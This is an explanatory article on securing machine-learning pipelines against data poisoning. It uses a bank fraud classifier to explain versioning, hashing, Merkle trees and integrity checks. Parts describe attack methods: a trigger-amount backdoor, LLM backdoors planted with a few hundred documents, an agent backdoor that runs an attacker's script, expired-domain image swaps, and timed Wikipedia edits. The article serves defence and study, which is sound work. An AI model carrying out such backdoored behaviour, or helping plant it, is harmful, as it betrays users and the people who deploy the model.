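# Data versioning, integrity checks and feature engineering in the security of machine-learning pipelines

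## How a model is built and where its data can be altered

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. Developers build it with a pipeline, a sequence of software steps that turns raw data into a trained and released model. Anyone who can change the data or code in the pipeline can change the model, and the change is hard to detect by inspecting the finished file, which is usually a long list of numbers. The usual defences include data versioning (keeping identified, retrievable snapshots of a dataset as it changes) and integrity checks (testing whether data have changed since a stated moment). Feature engineering is the work of choosing, computing, scaling and selecting features, the quantities that a model takes as input. It matters for security because it determines which parts of the raw data can influence the model, and therefore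 which parts an attacker can alter to affect it.

Most computer security relies on keeping outsiders out, but Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that people who assemble datasets often gather material from anonymous sources. An outsider can therefore leave corrupted data on the web for a collector to pick up, or send it in directly as the user of a chatbot or a spam filter. In *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021) listed attacks on every phase of the pipeline, from collection through to retraining.

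### A card-fraud classifier from raw data to release

A bank's card-fraud classifier is small enough to follow from end to end. *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection*, a chapter of the online textbook *Fraud Detection Handbook*, describes the standard method, which starts with a table of past transactions. Each row records the amount, time, customer, terminal (the device or checkout that took the payment) and a label, 1 for fraud and 0 for genuine. Typically, well under 1% of the rows are fraud.

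This raw export is the pipeline's first artifact. An artifact is any file that a pipeline takes in or puts out. Many people can write to the export. The payment processor that supplies the feed, a database administrator, or an attacker with the administrator's stolen password can change any field. The bank's investigators write many of the labels. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes how they call cardholders about suspicious transactions and mark each one genuine or fraudulent, but can check only a few alerts a day.

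Criminals can also add rows to the export by making purchases. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) studied how fraudsters might evade such a classifier, and assumed that a fraudster can set the amount and other details of a purchase but cannot change the fixed properties of the card. These purchases later become training rows. A bank learns that a transaction was fraudulent only after a complaint or an investigation, and the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline fraud detection system* notes that some frauds stay undetected for months. If the bank counts unreported transactions as genuine in the meantime, a thief who makes small purchases that nobody queries adds wrongly labelled rows to its training data without breaking into its systems.

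Next, a script cleans the export by dropping duplicates, converting currencies and removing malformed rows, and outputs a cleaned table. An employee who can edit the script can alter that table with a single line, for instance one that discards every fraud at a particular merchant. People outside the bank can alter it too, because the script will almost certainly import open-source packages, whose code runs with the script's permissions. A package author, or whoever has taken over the author's account, can therefore change any row that passes through.

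According to the Fraud Detection Handbook, it is close to impossible to tell fraud from genuine payments using a single raw transaction. A second script therefore computes features from the transaction history: the customer's average spending, the number of purchases that day and the location of earlier ones. The handbook's *Baseline feature transformation* adds a risk score for each terminal, defined as the average number of frauds there over windows of 1, 7 and 30 days, with a seven-day delay because labels arrive late. The artifact is now a feature table, and its contents depend on everyone upstream and on whoever maintains the feature code.

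Suppose a terminal had 40 transactions in one window and 4 of them were fraud, so its risk is 0.10. An investigator colluding with the merchant changes those four labels to genuine. The risk drops to zero for every later purchase whose window covers those days. Editing four cells in one file may therefore change dozens of feature rows in another.

The bank then splits the feature table by date, with older rows for training and newer ones for testing. The split produces two files, or one file and a list of row numbers. The bank trains several candidate models and keeps the one that does best on the test set. An employee or a credential thief who can edit the test set can therefore influence which model the bank picks. Because both sets come from the same table, an error that someone planted upstream can easily end up in both, and the model's answers are then marked correct when they repeat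 the error.

Training searches for the parameters θ, the numbers inside the model, that make its predictions h(xᵢ, θ) agree best with the labels yᵢ. In practice, the software reduces the total loss Σ L(yᵢ, h(xᵢ, θ)) over the training rows as far as it can, where L measures how wrong a prediction is. It computes the loss the same way for planted and legitimate rows, so it adjusts θ to fit both. Training produces a model file. The people who can affect this file during training are the data scientist who sets the options, the developers of the training library, and anyone with a login to the machine.

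Last, an engineer copies the model file to the servers that score live payments. An attacker who has stolen that engineer's credentials can swap the file without altering any data. The released model also affects later training data, because investigators label the alerts it raises and those labels go into the next training set. If the model has learned to pass a certain kind of fraud, investigators get no alerts about it, so the next training set will lack the labels that would have corrected the mistake, unless customers complain.

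### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means adding or changing training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Not every attacker can do both. Xiong and colleagues rank attackers by what they can do to data, and treat injecting new records as a weaker power than modifying existing ones. The thief with a stolen card can inject new records, while the corrupt investigator can modify existing ones.

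An attacker can often compromise a model just by injecting data into its training set. Goldblum and colleagues describe a 2008 attack on SpamBayes, an email filter that learned from messages labelled as spam. An attacker who fills spam with words from ordinary correspondence teaches the filter to associate those words with spam, and the filter then starts to reject legitimate mail. Because the damage is general, it is fairly easy to notice.

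A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, is harder to notice. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) contrasts backdoors, which may leave a model's accuracy on clean data intact, with label flipping, where the attacker assigns wrong labels to lower overall quality. The paper covers logistic regression, linear support vector machines and random forests on two image datasets, so the study of data poisoning is not confined to large neural networks. Random forests are also among the methods that the handbook rates highest for card fraud.

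In the bank's case, a fraud ring might choose the amount 613.70 as its trigger. Its members make several hundred purchases of 613.70 with their own cards, at risky terminals and at odd hours. Nobody has lost money, so nobody complains, and the purchases are correctly labelled genuine. The model may still learn to treat any payment of 613.70 as genuine, whatever the other features suggest, and the ring can then charge that amount to stolen cards. Hardly any payments in an ordinary test set are for 613.70, so the test score barely changes. Whether the attack works depends on the features. A decision tree can isolate an exact amount with two cuts, but not if amounts are rounded to the nearest hundred before the model receives them.

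### The 250-document study

In October 2025 a team from the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute challenged researchers' general assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed share of a large language model's training text. For the biggest models, that share would be an impractical number of documents.

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, each model was trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. They also trained the two smaller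 sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination with three random seeds.

The attack was meant to plant a harmless behaviour, making the model produce gibberish whenever it met a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random. The attack counted as successful if perplexity, roughly how improbable the tokens in a text are, rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

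The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked at all four model sizes and raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Success therefore depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training text. The same pattern appeared when the team fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a small dataset) to obey harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the success rate.

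The study has substantial limits, most of which the team stated. The largest model had 13 billion parameters. The researchers tested the pretrained models before the later training that turns such a model into an assistant, and did not check whether the backdoor would survive that training. In a side experiment with a different backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. In its own account, Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also argued that an attacker's main difficulty had always been getting documents into the training set at all, rather than the number required. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as feasible through public comment sections.

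In a follow-up from October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a backdoor meant to make a command-line agent download and run an attacker's script. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then turned them into agents using only clean data. In five runs with 250 poisoned documents, one run per setting, no agent downloaded and ran the script. When the poison made up 0.1% of the text, about half a million documents by their figures, the backdoor survived all the clean training that followed. The largest agent then issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters.

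Document counts are an imprecise way to compare the two studies, though, because the documents differ in length. The poisoning rates in the follow-up imply documents of about 200 tokens, against 1,680 in the gibberish study, so 250 of them carried roughly an eighth of the poison. The run with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, is a fairer match. In that run, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts with the rare-string trigger. This is only one run, but it suggests that the 250-document figure is specific to the gibberish attack and not a general threshold. None of these figures transfers to a fraud classifier, but they do show that a large amount of clean data doesn't protect a model by itself.

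### Hashes and signatures

If a few hundred records among millions can matter, the bank needs a way to detect any change, because spot checks will probably miss them. It can use a cryptographic hash function, which computes a short, fixed-length value from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same value, and even the smallest edit gives one that looks unrelated. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

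The function is cryptographic because nobody can feasibly find a second input with the same value. Guessing at random would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a 78-digit number. So the bank can hash the export on the day it arrives, keep the 64 characters as its reference hash, and hash the file again months later. If one label in ten million rows has changed, the two values will differ. The bank cannot tell from the comparison which label changed or who changed it.

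An attacker who can replace both the file and its reference hash can evade this check. A digital signature guards against this. The signer creates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. Signing software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the file, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the private key. The payment processor can sign each day's export, and the bank can check the signature when the file arrives.

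A valid signature shows only that someone who held that private key signed exactly these bytes. The bank still has to know that the key belongs to the processor and that nobody has stolen a copy, because a signature made with a stolen key is equally valid.

### Four questions about the same file

Calling a dataset "verified" can mean any of four things, and a bank that has established only one may believe it has established all four.

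An integrity check uses a reference hash to test whether data has the same bytes as before. Suppose the bank hashed its cleaned table on Tuesday and the hash still matches in June. If the corrupt investigator changed the labels on Monday, the hash matches because the table already contained the poisoned labels when the bank hashed it. A match also does not show where the table came from, since a file from an impostor keeps the same hash just as reliably as one from the processor.

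A payment processor's signature helps a bank verify the data's authenticity, meaning who supplied it. But an attacker could send the bank last year's export, complete with the processor's valid signature, so that the newest kinds of fraud never reach the training set. The signature also doesn't show how the processor compiled the data, perhaps from reports that merchants wrote themselves.

Provenance is the record of what the data were made from and by which steps. For the feature table, it would list the export, the cleaning script and the feature code, with their versions. Even a complete and accurate record doesn't make the table safe to use if the export was poisoned. The record may also be false if anyone on the team can edit it. Unless it includes the table's hash, someone can alter the table later and the record will no longer match it, with nothing in the record to show the change.

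The remaining question is whether the content of the data is harmless. Suppose an analyst checks the feature table on Friday and correctly finds nothing wrong. That finding applies only to Friday's file. It doesn't establish who supplied the file, what its history is, or whether it has been replaced by Monday. It may not even apply to what the model receives, since later processing can change the data. In image-scaling attacks, for example, a picture turns into a different one when software shrinks it.

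Testing a file by training a model on it can miss a behaviour that appears only when the file is mixed with other data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on 5,000 lists of numbers, written by a copy of the model under instructions to answer only in German. A user named Michael requested every list, and no list contained a German word. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists requested under other names or none, the model trained on the combined lists answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

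They explain that the poisoned lists alone leave two possible causes for the German, the number task and the name, and training tends to settle on the task. Clean lists rule out the task. Unrelated clean data did not have this effect. A small image classifier behaved in much the same way. Training it on 500 mislabelled digits with a white patch in the corner had little effect on how it classified other patched digits. When the researchers added 9,000 clean digits, the error rate on those other patched digits rose from 9.8% to 60.5%. A bank that tests a new supplier's transactions in isolation could therefore pass a file that does damage only after it is combined with the rest of the table.

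## Data versioning and how it fixes which data were used

Harmful rows can stay in a training table for months before anyone notices their effect. By then the table has changed many times, and the team has to work out which rows it used to train the released model. Data versioning makes this possible because anyone with the identifier of the training snapshot can fetch the same data again.

*Data Versioning and Lineage*, a textbook chapter, gives an example of what happens without data versioning. A data scientist exports a table and trains a model on it. Three weeks later, a colleague runs the same query and gets a different model because other staff have since added rows, corrected records and renamed a column. The code is identical in both runs, so versioning only the code would not explain the difference.

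Backups don't solve this either. The bank keeps them to recover from data loss, and it may overwrite last month's copy without knowing that a model depends on it. Conversely, Databricks, a data-platform company, warns users in *Work with table history* not to treat a table's version history as a long-term backup. An access log might show that an investigator edited the label column at 14:02, but usually not what the labels were before.

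### Content addressing and Merkle trees

A file name is a poor identifier because the rows in "march.csv" may change. Content addressing instead identifies a file by the cryptographic hash of its contents. Git, the version-control program most developers use, stores files this way. Identical files have the same address, so the store needs only one copy. An edited file gets a new address, and the old address still refers to the old bytes. Anyone who fetches a file can verify it by hashing it and comparing the result with its address. This check is necessary because an administrator could still overwrite the bytes stored under that address.

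A dataset may contain a million files and still needs a single identifier. The bank could hash a list of all the file hashes, but anyone checking one file would then need the whole list. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. The IETF, which publishes technical standards for the internet, defines one in its specification for public logs of website certificates. For a dataset, the steps are:

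1. Put a byte with the value 0 in front of each file and hash the result. These hashes are the leaves of the tree.
2. Join two neighbouring hashes, put a byte with the value 1 in front, and hash the result.
3. Repeat step 2 on the new hashes until only one, the root, remains.

The extra bytes distinguish files from pairs of hashes. Without them, an attacker could present the 64 bytes of two joined hashes as a file, producing a different dataset with the same root.

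Suppose the bank keeps its transactions in four monthly files, and someone changes one label in the March file.

| Hash | Input | Effect of the March edit |
|---|---|---|
| A | January file | none |
| B | February file | none |
| C | March file | changes |
| D | April file | none |
| AB | A and B | none |
| CD | C and D | changes |
| Root | AB and CD | changes |

Three of the seven hashes change. To find the difference, software compares the two roots, skips January and February because AB is unchanged, and follows CD down to C.

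An auditor who already has the root can check the March file without seeing the other three. The bank sends the file together with D and AB. The auditor hashes the file to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD. If the result equals the root, the file was in the dataset. The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, so four files need two hashes and 1,048,576 (2²⁰) files need 20. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take 640 bytes, while a full list of the file hashes would take about 34 megabytes. The auditor must have got the root earlier or from someone other than the bank, because the bank could build a new tree around an altered file.

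### How common tools identify a version

Course notes from Princeton University describe Git as four layers: stored objects, trees that give them readable names, commits that record the history of those trees, and references that map names to addresses. Each commit contains the hash of the one before it, so nobody can alter an old commit without changing the hash of every later one. Git used SHA-1 for these hashes and is now moving to SHA-256.

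Git handles large files badly, so developers often pair it with DVC (Data Version Control). DVC moves the data into a separate store and writes a small pointer file containing the data's hash, which the developer commits to Git. For a folder, DVC hashes a list of the files and their hashes. In an example from DVC's *Internal Directories and Files*, a folder of two images is stored as three items, one for each image and one for the list. Because this tree of hashes has a single level, checking one file in a folder of a million requires the whole list rather than 640 bytes. DVC normally uses MD5, an old hash function. According to the documentation of the build tool Dune, people can deliberately create two files with the same MD5 hash.

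lakeFS is a layer in front of cloud storage that adds commits and branches to everything kept there. Its commit ID is a digest of the commit's contents, computed through a two-level Merkle tree. The lower level consists of blocks that each list a run of neighbouring files, and the upper level lists the blocks. If one file changes, lakeFS rewrites one block and the upper list. The format lets each file's entry contain a SHA-256 hash or some other unique string, so a defender should find out which applies before treating the commit ID as a fingerprint of the data. By default lakeFS keeps every file forever, according to lakeFS's *Garbage Collection*.

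Banks more often keep transactions in a table format such as Apache Iceberg or Delta Lake, which stores a table as many data files plus metadata listing the files in each version. Under the *Iceberg Table Spec*, a snapshot ID is a unique number, and the metadata track data files by location. Delta Lake numbers its versions. Neither identifier depends on the content, so an administrator who overwrites a data file in place changes the data in a version without changing its identifier. The Iceberg specification forbids altering a file after writing it, but an attacker can ignore that rule.

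Hugging Face, the largest public host of machine-learning datasets, keeps them in Git repositories and identifies large files by SHA-256. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* describes a "super-squash" command that collapses a repository's whole history into one commit.

| Tool | Identifier of a version | Does it depend on the content? | How old versions can disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git with DVC | Git commit hash, leading to an MD5 hash of the data | Yes | A forced upload can drop commits, and anyone with delete rights can remove the stored data |
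| lakeFS | Commit ID | Yes, through the entry for each file | Commits remain, but a cleanup job can delete their files |
| Apache Iceberg | Snapshot number | No | Snapshots expire under a retention policy |
| Delta Lake on Databricks | Version number | No | A cleanup command deletes old data files, by default after 7 days |
| Hugging Face | Git commit hash, with SHA-256 for large files | Yes | A super-squash permanently removes earlier commits |

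### Movable names and pinned hashes

People rarely type commit hashes and instead use the name of a branch or tag. A branch moves forward with every commit. A tag labels one particular commit and is supposed to stay there, but someone with enough permission can usually delete it and recreate it on another commit.

The loading function described in Hugging Face's *Load* accepts a branch, a tag or a commit hash. According to Hugging Face's *Datasets documentation*, the default for community datasets is the branch "main". Suppose the bank adds a public list of merchant categories to its features and loads it from "main" in March. In April a thief takes over the publisher's account and uploads an altered list. The bank's retraining job in May loads the altered list without an error, although nobody at the bank has changed any code. If the script had specified March's commit hash, the job would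 have loaded March's list. If the thief had erased that commit, the job would have stopped, alerting the bank's staff to a problem.

Tags have the same weakness. *Versioned Data*, a catalogue of threats to training datasets, describes an attacker who labels poisoned data "gold-standard v3" in a registry so that users can't distinguish them from trusted data.

A developer can refer to a dataset version by a readable name and still pin the data. When DVC imports a dataset from another repository, it records both the name the developer requested and the commit hash that name pointed to at the time. The import stays at that hash until someone runs an update command. Most of the remaining risk lies in the update and in the file that contains the hash. Anyone who can edit that file can change the pin, but the edit appears in the code history.

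Pinning a version number in a table format is weaker because it protects the bank from later changes to the table but not from someone overwriting the underlying files. *Data Versioning and Lineage* suggests using Delta tables for the warehouse and DVC to pin the extract used in a training run.

### Tracing a fault and repairing the model

Suppose the bank finds in June that its classifier approves almost every payment at one terminal. The bank has daily versions of each artifact going back to March, when the classifier still worked.

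Comparing the March and June exports shows which files differ, and lakeFS aims to do this in time proportional to the size of the difference, not the size of the dataset. An analyst must then compare the two copies of a changed file to find the rows that differ. If the colluding investigator was responsible, the analyst will find four labels changed from fraud to genuine. The feature tables alone would show dozens of changed risk scores but not what caused the changes, which is a good reason to version the raw export as well.

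When the table has changed too much for a comparison to be useful, the bank can search by bisection. Git's bisect command does this for code, using a binary search between a known good commit and a known bad one. For data, the bank trains a model on the middle version and tests it for the fault. If the fault is there, the cause lies in the earlier half, and otherwise in the later half. The bank then repeats the test on that half. Sixty-four candidate versions take 6 training runs and 1,000 take about 10, which requires little compute for a fraud classifier but a great deal for a large language model.

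The bank must keep the code, settings and random seed the same in every run, so that only the data vary. It should also force every processing step to run again. DVC normally reuses a step's earlier results when its declared inputs are unchanged. In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) found that this rule would have reused an out-of-date result in 3.3% of commits across 714 public pipelines.

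Bisection works best when one version introduced the whole fault. *Versioned Data* describes an attacker who instead adds a few mislabelled records to each release. In the gibberish experiments, 100 poisoned documents had no effect and 250 were enough. If an attacker added 25 a week to a similar dataset, the backdoor would therefore appear between the fifth and tenth weeks. Bisection would identify the week when the total became large enough, but removing only that week's documents would leave most of the poison in the dataset.

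Once the bank knows the cause, it can return to an earlier version. On Databricks, the RESTORE command adds a new version with the old contents, so the faulty version remains available as evidence until the next cleanup. Databricks warns that programs reading the table continuously may treat restored rows as new and process them twice. In the bank's pipeline, this could inflate a feature such as the number of purchases that day, so the bank should recompute its features from the restored table. Rolling back also removes every genuine row added since the earlier version. If the analyst knows which rows are bad, correcting them in the latest version loses less data. Either way, customers' payments still go through the faulty model until the bank retrains and replaces it.

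The same export may have fed other models. To find them, the bank needs a record of every training run. *Data Versioning and Lineage* recommends recording the code commit, the software environment, the training and validation data, and the random seed, each with a fixed identifier. An analyst can then trace the bad export to the feature tables made from it, and from those tables to the models trained on them. This search will miss any model trained without a record.

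### Storage and the duty to delete

Storing every version in full would be expensive. If 5% of the files in a 1-terabyte feature table change each day, a year of complete daily copies takes 365 terabytes, while storing each distinct file once takes about 19. Hugging Face charges $18 per terabyte per month for private storage, falling to $14 above 200 terabytes. At those prices, the monthly bill at the end of the year is about $5,100 for complete copies and $350 for storing each distinct file once.

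The storage saved depends on how the bank divides its data. DVC stores whole files, so changing one label in a single 50-gigabyte export adds another 50 gigabytes. If the bank kept one file per day of transactions, the same edit would add only that day's file.

Short retention saves money but can make versioning useless for this purpose. By default, recent Databricks releases block queries for table versions more than 7 days old. Some card fraud stays undetected for months, so a bank that keeps the default will often lose the clean version before it knows it is needed.

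Keeping every version forever can conflict with data-protection laws such as the European Union's GDPR, which can oblige the bank to erase a customer's data. As lakeFS explains in its announcement of retention policies, a file that a user deletes from the current version stays accessible through earlier commits. Removing the customer's rows from an old file changes the file's hash and the hash of every commit that depends on it. If the bank rewrites the history, the identifiers in its training records no longer match any stored version. If it keeps the commits but deletes the files, it can no longer retrain on them, and it loses other customers' rows in the same files. lakeFS takes the second approach. Its cleanup job leaves the commit in place, and a request for a deleted file returns the error "410 Gone".

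Complete deletion is also hard. lakeFS won't remove a file that still exists in the latest version of any branch, so one forgotten branch is enough to preserve it. A reply on the lakeFS forum to a user asking about GDPR advised deleting the file from all historical versions and branches before running the cleanup. GitLab's *Purge Git data*, an internal staff procedure, warns that data can remain on the server even after a user rewrites the history.

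The bank can reduce the conflict by encrypting each customer's rows with a separate key before versioning them. Destroying a customer's key makes those rows unreadable in every version, while the hashes of the encrypted files still match. The bank's lawyers would have to decide whether this counts as erasure, and the bank would have to protect the keys as carefully as the data. It would also have to control who can order deletions, because an insider could use a deletion request to destroy evidence of an attack.

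### Data poisoned before the first snapshot

If the investigator changes the labels before the first snapshot, the bank has no clean version to compare with or return to. Bisection can't begin, because it needs a starting version that worked.

If the bank had saved a snapshot of the labels as its staff first entered them, comparing it with the later version would reveal this investigator's edit. Earlier snapshots would not help against the fraud ring that planted purchases of 613.70, because those rows described real payments from the moment they arrived. Nor would they help against web text that someone poisoned before the collector downloaded it.

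Versioning is still useful if the bank learns of the trigger another way, perhaps from a police investigation. The bank can search its snapshots for purchases of 613.70, list the models trained on them, and retrain one without those rows, keeping everything else unchanged. If the new model stops approving stolen cards at that amount, the bank has good evidence that those rows were the cause. These steps would not have alerted the bank to the trigger.

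### An attacker with permission to commit

*Versioned Data* gives the example of a junior contractor with broad write permissions who uploads a poisoned dataset from a laptop. The upload creates a valid version with a matching hash, and pipelines that follow the branch will train on it at their next run.

A pipeline with a pinned hash is safe until someone updates the pin, so the update is a natural point for review. With lakeFS, the bank could also require the contractor to work on a separate branch, which a colleague merges only after checking the changes. The colleague would see every changed file, but if 5% of the files change on an ordinary day, a few hundred false rows are easy to miss.

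After an attack, the version history may help identify the culprit. Databricks records which user made each write to a table, although an attacker using a stolen password will appear under the victim's name. In Git, the committer's own computer supplies the name on a commit, so without a signature the name is weak evidence of who made the commit.

A contractor who can also rewrite the version history can remove the poisoned version after the model has trained on it. The bank should give that permission to other people and keep a copy of each root hash where the contractor can't reach it. Someone holding an old root and a new one can then use the consistency proof in the IETF specification to confirm that the new dataset begins with all the old entries, unchanged and in the same order. For 1,048,576 entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. It doesn't detect poisoned rows that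 a contractor appends. The method suits raw exports, which only grow, but not a cleaned table that staff legitimately correct. According to the specification, a dishonest operator could show different histories to different people, so those who hold the roots need to compare them.

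## Integrity checks and what they detect

Keeping old root hashes out of a contractor's reach helps only if somebody later compares them with the data. This comparison is the integrity check. It is reliable, but how strong a match is as evidence against tampering depends on when the bank computed the reference hash, where it keeps the hash and who can change it.

### The reference hash

Suppose the bank's cleaning script writes the cleaned table to a folder and saves the table's hash in a text file beside it. Checking the table against that hash will reveal damage from a failing disk or an interrupted copy, but not tampering by an employee with write access to the folder, who can replace both files. To detect such tampering, the bank can sign the hash or move it to a system where the employee can't write.

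If the payment processor computes the reference before sending the export, the bank can detect changes made in transit. A hash taken after cleaning would miss them. The worst arrangement is probably a nightly job that refreshes the reference whenever the table has changed. It avoids false alarms about legitimate corrections, but it accepts a malicious edit after one night.

It is safer to change the reference only when a named person approves the revision. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, other American agencies and counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends something close to this. It advises organisations to hash data in storage and in transit, sign each dataset on receipt, and have whoever revises a dataset sign the revision. It also recommends an append-only record of changes, so that no single person can alter the data undetected.

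The checking program needs the same protection. An employee who can edit it can delete the comparison and leave the message "verified" in place.

### Links whose content changes

Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses rather than as pictures. LAION-400M, for instance, lists about 400 million addresses with captions, and anyone who wants to train on it downloads the pictures from those addresses. Storage costs, copyright and privacy discourage maintainers from distributing the pictures themselves. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described an attack on this arrangement that they called split-view poisoning, in which people who download the dataset receive a different picture from the one the maintainer saw when indexing the address.

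An attacker can swap the pictures by buying an expired domain, which lets them serve any file at the old addresses. The attacker can't change the captions, which are in the maintainer's list.

The team looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also had it for sale. They then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of any one of the datasets, which is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M.

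The table gives their figures for a $1,000 budget, along with three datasets that appeared after the paper's first version. In the paper's text, the range for the original ten is 0.02% to 0.79%, slightly above the minimums listed here. The last column shows which datasets had published image hashes by the paper's 2024 revision.

| Dataset and release year | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000, at least | Image hashes |
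|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig, 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | Yes |
| FaceScrub, 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | Yes |
| VGG Face, 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | No |
| Conceptual Captions 3M, 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | SHA-256, added after the team's warning |
| Conceptual 12M, 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | SHA-256, added after the warning |
| LAION-400M, 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | SHA-256, added after the warning |
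| LAION-2B-en, 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | SHA-256, added after the warning |
| LAION-2B-multi, 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | SHA-256, added after the warning |
| LAION-1B-nolang, 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | SHA-256, added after the warning |
| COYO-700M, 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | Perceptual hashes only |
| OBELISC, 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% | No |
| Falcon RefinedWeb, 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% | No |
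| MMC4-FF, 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% | No |

Older datasets are easier to poison because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on domains that an attacker could buy for under $1,000.

Poisoning an old list works only if people still download from it. To check whether they did, the team bought six lapsed domains per dataset and logged the requests, answering each with a "not found" error. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if the visitor requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses on those domains and at least half of the visitor's requests there were for that dataset. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

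They also tested whether the attack would work without control of the captions. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) whose domains were for sale for $1,000 in total, then trained an image-and-text model on the result. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of trials. The attack made a safety filter flag a harmless picture as explicit more than 90% of the time.

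### Why hashing stops the swap, and what it costs

Hashing defeats split-view poisoning if the maintainer hashes each picture while indexing it and publishes the hashes with the addresses. The download program hashes each picture it receives and discards any whose hash doesn't match the published one. An attacker who has bought the domain would have to produce a poisoned picture with the same SHA-256 hash as the original, which is infeasible.

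Hash checks also reject images that websites have changed for ordinary reasons. Compressing an image again, cropping it or uploading a sharper version changes its hash. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018 and downloaded the images again from the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. A hash check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online.

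Almost all of those 1.8 million were probably harmless. The team searched this dataset for domains that had changed both owner and pictures, and found one suspicious case, a domain speculator serving advertisements. A similar search of LAION-400M found no attack either. Turning on the check therefore means losing a large part of an old dataset to block an attack that neither search found in use. That trade-off is reasonable for a model that approves payments but poor for a hobby project. The loss should be smaller for a recent list, since websites have had less time to change their pictures.

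Published hashes protect only people whose download program checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes before the study, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, the team found only one that could verify them. The team also added an option to check SHA-256 hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged.

A hash check's value also depends on what the maintainer hashed and when. LAION had earlier released a version of its largest collection with hashes of the image addresses and captions, which would still match if someone replaced every picture. For LAION-400M, nobody saved the original image files, according to the paper. The hashes that LAION later published must therefore come from a later download, and any picture that an attacker had swapped before that download would pass the check.

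### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is meant to stay the same, or nearly so, when a picture changes slightly. One simple method shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares and records whether each square is brighter than the average, giving 64 bits. Recompressing the picture rarely changes many of those bits, so most of the 1.8 million rejected images would probably pass.

This tolerance also helps attackers, who can put poison in the fine detail that a perceptual hash discards, or adjust a quite different picture until its squares match. Carlini and colleagues concluded that switching to perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attack. Perceptual hashes, such as those in COYO-700M, are still useful for finding duplicates and for separating changed pictures that look similar from those that clearly don't, but they don't protect the dataset's users from a deliberate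 attack.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia distributes its text as complete snapshots, which avoids the problem of changing links. But anyone can edit the articles, and a snapshot preserves whatever an article contained when it was copied. In a frontrunning attack, the attacker makes a malicious edit just before the article is copied. Moderators revert most vandalism quickly and may remove the edit from the website within minutes, but it stays in the snapshot.

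The attacker needs to know when the copying software will reach a particular article. When Carlini and colleagues studied the English Wikipedia, its snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several jobs ran side by side, each going through its share of the articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed. The attacker can therefore estimate the time for article i as

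tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev),

where t₀ is the start of the current snapshot and "prev" marks the times from the one before. If the previous snapshot reached an article 9 hours and 20 minutes after it began, the next will reach it after about 9 hours and 20 minutes too. Most of these predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes.

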